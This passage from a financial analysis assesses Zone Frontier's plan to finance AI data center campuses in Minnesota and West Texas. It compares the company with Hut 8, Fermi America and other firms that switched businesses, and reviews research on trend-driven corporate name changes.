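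Zone Frontier does not appear to have signed a construction loan for either campus. It would have to report a signed loan of this size to the SEC within four business days, but it can hold talks without announcing them. Borrowers and lenders usually agree on a short list of terms first. The lender's engineers and lawyers then examine the project, often for several months, before the two sides sign and the lender provides any money. Zone Frontier is targeting first revenue by the end of March, which leaves little time to arrange a loan, unless it pays for the first phase with equity instead.

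### What the first 200 MW in Texas could cost

The West Texas campus would cost at least three times as much as the Minnesota project, and probably more. The cost range is wide partly because the planned 200 MW may be utility power, which would leave only about 145 MW for computers.

| West Texas, first phase | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Critical IT load | 145 MW | 200 MW |
| Cost per megawatt | $10 million | $13 million |
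| Construction | $1.45 billion | $2.6 billion |
| First payment, due by March 2027 | $100 million | $100 million |
| Left to raise | $1.35 billion | $2.5 billion |

Even the high estimate leaves out a gas plant, which the company may need if it can't get enough power from the grid. If lenders paid for 70% of construction, the owners would have to supply $435 million to $780 million. The first payment would cover less than a quarter of that, and HST isn't likely to pay for much of the rest.

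Lenders are unlikely to help with the first payment. No tenant has signed for the campus, and its power supply is uncertain, so a bank would have no income to lend against. Zone Frontier would have to use its own cash or sell something. Developers often bring in a larger investor at this stage, such as an infrastructure fund, which provides most of the money in return for most of the project. That would be sensible for a company of this size, though its shareholders would then own much less than 95% of the campus.

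### Can the company avoid selling more shares?

Zone Frontier says Minnesota needs no more dilutive financing. This is plausible if construction costs stay below about $11.5 million a megawatt and a lender agrees to a large loan. But the statement covers only Minnesota, so the company could still sell many new shares to pay for West Texas.

How many depends partly on whether the $140 million includes the Minnesota partners' money. The table compares two possibilities, leaving out office costs and any cash the company had left from before August.

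| Millions of dollars | Partners pay a fifth | Zone Frontier pays it all |
|---|---|---|
| Raised from shares and Dogecoin, after fees | 127 | 127 |
| Zone Frontier's equity in Minnesota | 112 | 140 |
| Left over, or still short | 15 | −13 |
| First West Texas payment | 100 | 100 |
| Still to raise | 85 | 113 |

If the company raised this money by selling shares at $3.31, it would issue 26 million to 34 million new shares. Existing investors, including those with pre-funded warrants, would keep 22% to 28% of the company. The real outcome would probably be worse for them, because buyers of so many new shares would want a discount and perhaps more warrants.

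The company could use the August money for West Texas instead, since CleanCore Solutions didn't reserve the proceeds for Minnesota when it announced the sale. But then it would no longer have the equity it has promised for Minnesota, the only campus with a tenant.

Zone Frontier could also borrow against its stake in Minnesota, sell part of that stake, or ask HST for more time. Asking for more time seems the most attractive option, because HST would struggle to find another buyer willing to pay $100 million on the original schedule. The payment is due before Texas regulators are likely to decide how much power new campuses can have.

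Raising money in the stock market has become harder since August. On November 5, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% in a sell-off of AI shares, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction. All of these worries apply to Zone Frontier, a small developer that has to pay for a Texas campus. Its shares fell 14.9% on November 6.

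## How have other companies that switched to AI data centers fared?

Most of the companies that have signed the largest AI leases had electricity, or a firm claim to it, before they had tenants. Hut 8, a former bitcoin miner, has $35.4 billion of rent under contract. Fermi America, which has a huge site next to Potter County, had no tenant in its first year, and its shares have lost about 90% of their value since it went public. Neither company has yet opened a building for an AI tenant.

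| | Hut 8 | Fermi America | Zone Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier business | Bitcoin mining | None | Cleaning equipment, then Dogecoin |
| Land | Several campuses, including Beacon Point in Texas | 99-year lease on about 5,769 acres | 30-year lease on more than 4,000 acres, plus the Minnesota site |
| Power | 1,000 MW agreement at Beacon Point; about 200 MW live for its newest lease | 200 MW from a utility; gas plants planned | 20 MW live in Minnesota; none mentioned for Potter County |
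| Tenants | $35.4 billion of leases | One lease, $6.5 billion, not closed in September | One contract, $800 million |
| Financing | Project-level funding planned for the newest lease | About $2 billion of shares and other financing | $100 million share sale; no construction loan announced |
| AI buildings open | None | None | None |
| Share price | Up 12% on the newest lease | $2.10 in November, against $21 at its offering | Down 78% from August to November 11 |

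### Hut 8 and the value of an old grid connection

A bitcoin mine is a warehouse full of computers that earn new coins by doing huge numbers of simple calculations. The machines are useless for AI, and the buildings usually lack the cooling and backup power that an AI tenant wants. But a large mine uses as much electricity as a small city, so its owner has already waited for the grid studies and paid for the substation. Miners such as Hut 8, Core Scientific and CleanSpark therefore had power to offer when AI companies ran short of it.

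CleanCore had no comparable electrical infrastructure. It assembled cleaning equipment, which takes little power, and it bought its Dogecoin instead of mining it. Holding coins, even several hundred million of them, doesn't require a company to own transformers.

On December 1, 2026, Hut 8 (2026) announced an 18-year, $7.2 billion lease with an unnamed developer of frontier AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Hut 8 Launches 200 MW AI Data Center Build-Out* (2026), the project will use about 200 MW of capacity that is already connected and live. Hut 8 hopes to finish it in the second quarter of 2027, at most seven months after the announcement. Zone Frontier aims to fund the same amount of capacity in West Texas by 2029.

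Hut 8 is probably making room by moving out a bitcoin miner. secwatch.observer's summary of the company's SEC filing, *Hut 8 signs 18-year $7.2B lease with frontier AI developer* (2026), describes a notice to remove about 200 MW from a colocation agreement with American Bitcoin (ABTC), a mining company that Hut 8 set up and controls. The amended agreement provides for $25 million upfront, $25 million for the removal, and up to $410.7 million over 36 months.

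If those payments go to ABTC as compensation, which seems likely, Hut 8 could pay about $2.3 million a megawatt to get its own power back. The price is an imperfect guide because the two companies are related, but at that rate, an amount equal to Zone Frontier's entire market value on November 11 would buy only about 12 MW.

Hut 8 also gets more rent per megawatt than Zone Frontier. Its lease averages $400 million a year and rises 3% annually, so the tenant would pay about $307 million in the first year and an average of about $353 million over the first ten. That is $1.76 million a year for each megawatt of utility power. Cerebras's $80 million a year is $1.45 million on the same basis. Hut 8's lease is also triple-net, so the tenant pays property taxes, insurance and maintenance. If Zone Frontier has to pay those in Minnesota, the gap is wider.

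The two companies also present their contracts differently. Hut 8 put the $7.2 billion in the title of its release, although its lease could bring in about $21.3 billion over 38 years with two ten-year renewals. Zone Frontier has promoted its $3 billion figure.

Hut 8 has succeeded with a new site as well as with old mines. Its Beacon Point campus in Texas has a 15-year lease worth at least $9.8 billion, and is probably the 1-gigawatt Texas site that Blockspace's *Hut 8 Q3 earnings* listed among four projects still in development in late 2025. Hut 8 had to develop that site from the start, much as Zone Frontier would in Texas, but it applied for power earlier and had far more money. Blockspace counted 13,696 bitcoin on Hut 8's balance sheet, which would be worth about $830 million even at the much lower price of early December 2026. Hut 8 also had a $200 million credit line.

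Hut 8 also had a $1 billion at-the-market program, so it was prepared to dilute its shareholders. But Hut 8 was worth several billion dollars at the time, whereas Zone Frontier's program is far larger than the company's market value.

On a 2026 earnings call, an analyst asked Hut 8's chief executive, Asher Genoot, how investors should tell real developers from companies that only call themselves developers. Genoot said that Hut 8 finds power, secures the site and the grid connection, signs tenants with good credit, arranges financing, and then builds (Hut 8, 2026). He was describing his own company's process, so Hut 8 naturally passes this test, but it is still a sensible one. Zone Frontier does reasonably well on it in Minnesota, where it has some live power and a tenant and now needs a loan. In Potter County, it started with the land rather than with power.

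Even Hut 8 hasn't shown that it can complete the switch to AI data centers. Insider Monkey's *Hut 8 (HUT) Has $26.6B in Leases, but Where Is the Revenue?*, published in October, reports that $72.5 million of the company's $74.9 million in second-quarter revenue came from computing services, and that its first leased AI building won't open until the second quarter of 2027. The December project is also the first that the company will build in-house. Investors seem willing to wait, as the shares rose 12% on the news, according to CoinLab's *Hut 8 signs 18-year, $7.2B AI data center lease* (2026).

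### Fermi America, the neighbor near Amarillo

Rick Perry, a former Texas governor and US energy secretary, and the investor Toby Neugebauer founded Fermi America in 2025 to build Project Matador, a data center campus with its own power plants in Carson County. Fermi didn't switch from another business, but it is a useful comparison because it tried, with much more money, to do roughly what Zone Frontier would have to do one county to the west.

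Fermi went public in October 2025 at $21 a share. It raised $785 million, according to AJ Bell's *Fermi kicks off Matador build with 'strong' third-quarter foundation*, and said it would have a gigawatt of power online by the end of 2026. Around the listing, investors valued it at as much as $19 billion, though it had no revenue or tenants.

Fermi had a letter of intent with a prospective tenant whose credit was rated investment-grade. In November 2025 the tenant agreed to advance up to $150 million for construction. Converge Digest's *Fermi faces market turbulence as first Project Matador tenant steps back* reports that the tenant's exclusive negotiating period ended on December 9 and the agreement to advance the money ended two days later. Fermi had not drawn any of the money.

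The last slide of a November presentation to investors showed that the talks were running late, according to Cleanview, which tracks energy and data center projects. When an analyst asked about the delay, Neugebauer said they were only three weeks behind. Fermi's shares fell 34% when the agreement ended, and in January 2026 investors sued, alleging that the company had overstated demand and hidden how much it relied on one tenant's money.

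A shortage of electricity doesn't obviously explain why the tenant left. Xcel Energy, the parent of Southwestern Public Service, was due to deliver the first 86 MW of Fermi's grid power in January, according to Bisnow's *Rick Perry's Fermi Loses $150M In Construction Funding From Prospective Tenant*. This is worrying for Zone Frontier because Fermi lost its tenant despite having land, money and a utility contract in nearly the same place.

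Over the next few months, Fermi's board fired Neugebauer amid allegations of misconduct, and he sued for wrongful termination. In May, Bloomberg (2026) described the project as largely unfinished. That same month, Fermi (2026) announced that it had closed about $785 million in equipment financing and advanced about 11 GW of permitted capacity. That capacity far exceeded what customers had agreed to buy.

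In August, Fermi finally signed a tenant, the AI cloud company TensorWave. According to 金融界's Chinese market report *美股异动丨Fermi大涨超25%，斩获65亿美元AI数据中心租约* (2026), the lease is binding, covers a building supported by 222 MW, and should bring in about $6.5 billion over 15 years. The report says Fermi's shares rose more than 25%, to as high as $7.39. Two days later, Fermi (2026) listed the lease among its achievements for the quarter, along with a new chief executive, three gas turbines and more than $431 million of new capital.

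But on September 22, Fermi moved the deal's closing date to October 31 because the two sides were still discussing a guaranty for the tenant's payments (Fermi, 2026). Fermi had already announced the lease as binding, but the guaranty would help determine how much it could borrow against the rent.

It isn't clear whether the lease closed by the new date. Goldenstein (2026) reported on October 30 that Perry had lost his board seat after a turbulent ownership battle with Neugebauer (*Rick Perry booted from board of Fermi data center he created*). By November 23 the shares were at $2.10 and had not gone above $3.02 in four weeks, according to Earnings Feed's *FRMI*. Five insiders sold $5.3 million of stock on November 19, but this is weak evidence of what they think of the company, because executives often sell on the same day to pay tax on shares they have just received.

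Fermi's public offering, equipment financing and summer fundraising total about $2 billion, if none of the sums overlap. Zone Frontier's August share sale and its Dogecoin brought in about a sixteenth of that. If both companies look for tenants around Amarillo, Fermi can offer a utility contract and turbines, and it badly needs customers, so Zone Frontier would have to offer something better or cheaper.

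### New Era and Z Squared

New Era Energy & Digital is closer to Zone Frontier in size. It was called New Era Helium until August 2025 and produced helium and natural gas, mostly in New Mexico. It planned a campus with a partner, Sharon AI, near Odessa in West Texas, where it assembled 438 acres. It later agreed to buy out Sharon AI's half for $70 million.

As a gas producer, New Era had a better reason than a cleaning company to enter the AI data center business, because it knew the fuel that many Texas campuses plan to burn. But besides gas, it still needed turbines, permits, a tenant and a great deal of money. Even so, its shares rose several-fold in the months after it changed its name.

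In December 2025 a short seller, Fuzzy Panda Research, published a report attacking New Era. Short sellers profit when a share price falls, so their reports call for caution. That month New Mexico's attorney general also sued New Era and others, accusing them of avoiding the cost of plugging old wells. Although these are only allegations, a lender would want to know how much the wells might cost before financing a campus.

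Z Squared's earlier business, like Zone Frontier's, was Dogecoin. In April 2025 it agreed to merge with Coeptis Therapeutics, a small listed biotechnology company, and to contribute about 9,000 mining machines. Z Squared mined its coins, so it had experience running computers around the clock. But the machines can't run AI models, and small miners often rent space from a landlord who keeps the grid connection when they leave. This is why Hut 8 has the stronger position in its arrangement with ABTC.

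### What research on name changes has found

Investors have long paid more for companies that rename themselves after a fashionable technology. Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001), in *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, studied 95 companies that took internet-related names between June 1998 and July 1999. They measured each company's abnormal return, the part of its share price change that general market movements don't explain. If a share gains 30% while comparable shares gain 5%, the abnormal return is about 25%.

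The average abnormal return was about 74% over the ten days around the announcement. Companies with hardly any internet business gained about as much as those that already worked online. The gains showed no sign of fading afterward, but the study covered a period before the dot-com crash, so it can't show whether the shares were worth holding for several years.

After the dot-com crash, companies could gain by dropping their dot-com names. *Managerial Actions in Response to a Market Downturn* (Cooper, Khorana, Osobov and colleagues, 2005) found abnormal returns of about 64% over the 60 days around announcements of these changes. It's hard to see how both adding and dropping a dot-com name could have improved the underlying businesses so much, so investors seem to have been responding largely to the label.

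Research on the blockchain boom of 2017 and early 2018 is more useful for judging Zone Frontier, because it separates companies with real projects from those with vague plans. *Riding the Blockchain Mania* (Cheng, De Franco, Jiang and Lin, 2019) examined the first 8-K filing in which each company mentioned blockchain. Investors bid up the shares of companies with vague plans over about a week, but the shares lost most of that gain over the following month. Akyildirim, Corbet, Sensoy and colleagues (2020) found that share prices became more volatile after companies adopted blockchain-related names.

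Long Blockchain is the best-known case. The bottled drinks company was called Long Island Iced Tea until December 2017, when it announced its new name and its shares nearly tripled in a day. It planned to buy 1,000 bitcoin mining machines but dropped the idea within weeks. Nasdaq delisted the shares in 2018. In 2021, the SEC revoked their registration and charged three people with insider trading. One of them had bought shares before the announcement and made more than $160,000 within hours of it.

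The companies that switched to AI in 2025 and 2026 did so too recently for anyone to know how they will do over five years. Early share price gains wouldn't show that they will do well, since the dot-com companies had those too.

### Is Zone Frontier another Long Blockchain?

Zone Frontier and Long Blockchain were both tiny, money-losing consumer or cleaning-products companies that moved into a business investors were excited about and changed their names. But Long Blockchain had no customer for its new business and never bought the machines for it. Zone Frontier has a ten-year contract with a chip company that has its own reasons to want the space, and its site has some live power.

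Zone Frontier's shares haven't followed the usual pattern either, falling steeply after its name change instead of jumping. The new name doesn't mention AI, and the company had already announced the switch in June, so the name change offered little news. The August share sale may also have weighed on the price.

The Cerebras contract makes it much less likely that the whole plan exists in name only, but it doesn't make the campus likely to open on time. Fermi had a named tenant and a lease eight times as large, and its shares still fell by more than two-thirds in the following three months. Once a contract is signed, the risk depends on more ordinary questions, such as who guarantees the rent, whether a bank will lend, and whether the building will be ready before the tenant can leave.

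The contract also contains nothing about Texas, where Zone Frontier has no announced tenant. Its position there is much like Fermi's in late 2025 or New Era's after its name change, but it has less money than Fermi and, unlike New Era, no gas business. An investor who values the Texas land as if it already had a tenant like Cerebras would be making the mistake described in the blockchain research.

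None of these comparisons shows how likely Zone Frontier is to succeed. People remember Long Blockchain because it was absurd, and they write about Hut 8 because its leases are large. Companies that announced a data center, failed to raise the money and quietly dropped the plan get much less attention. Leaving them out makes the switch look easier than it is, and choosing only the scandals makes it look hopeless. The 95 dot-com companies are better evidence because the researchers collected name changes over a set period, regardless of how the companies later fared.

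Riot Platforms was a small veterinary and biotechnology company called Bioptix until October 2017, when it became Riot Blockchain. Many people mocked it alongside Long Blockchain, but it went on to build one of the largest bitcoin mines in the United States at Rockdale, Texas. In January 2026, it agreed to lease data center space there to the chipmaker AMD for ten years. That was more than eight years after the name change, and Riot had spent much of that time acquiring the power that AMD wanted.
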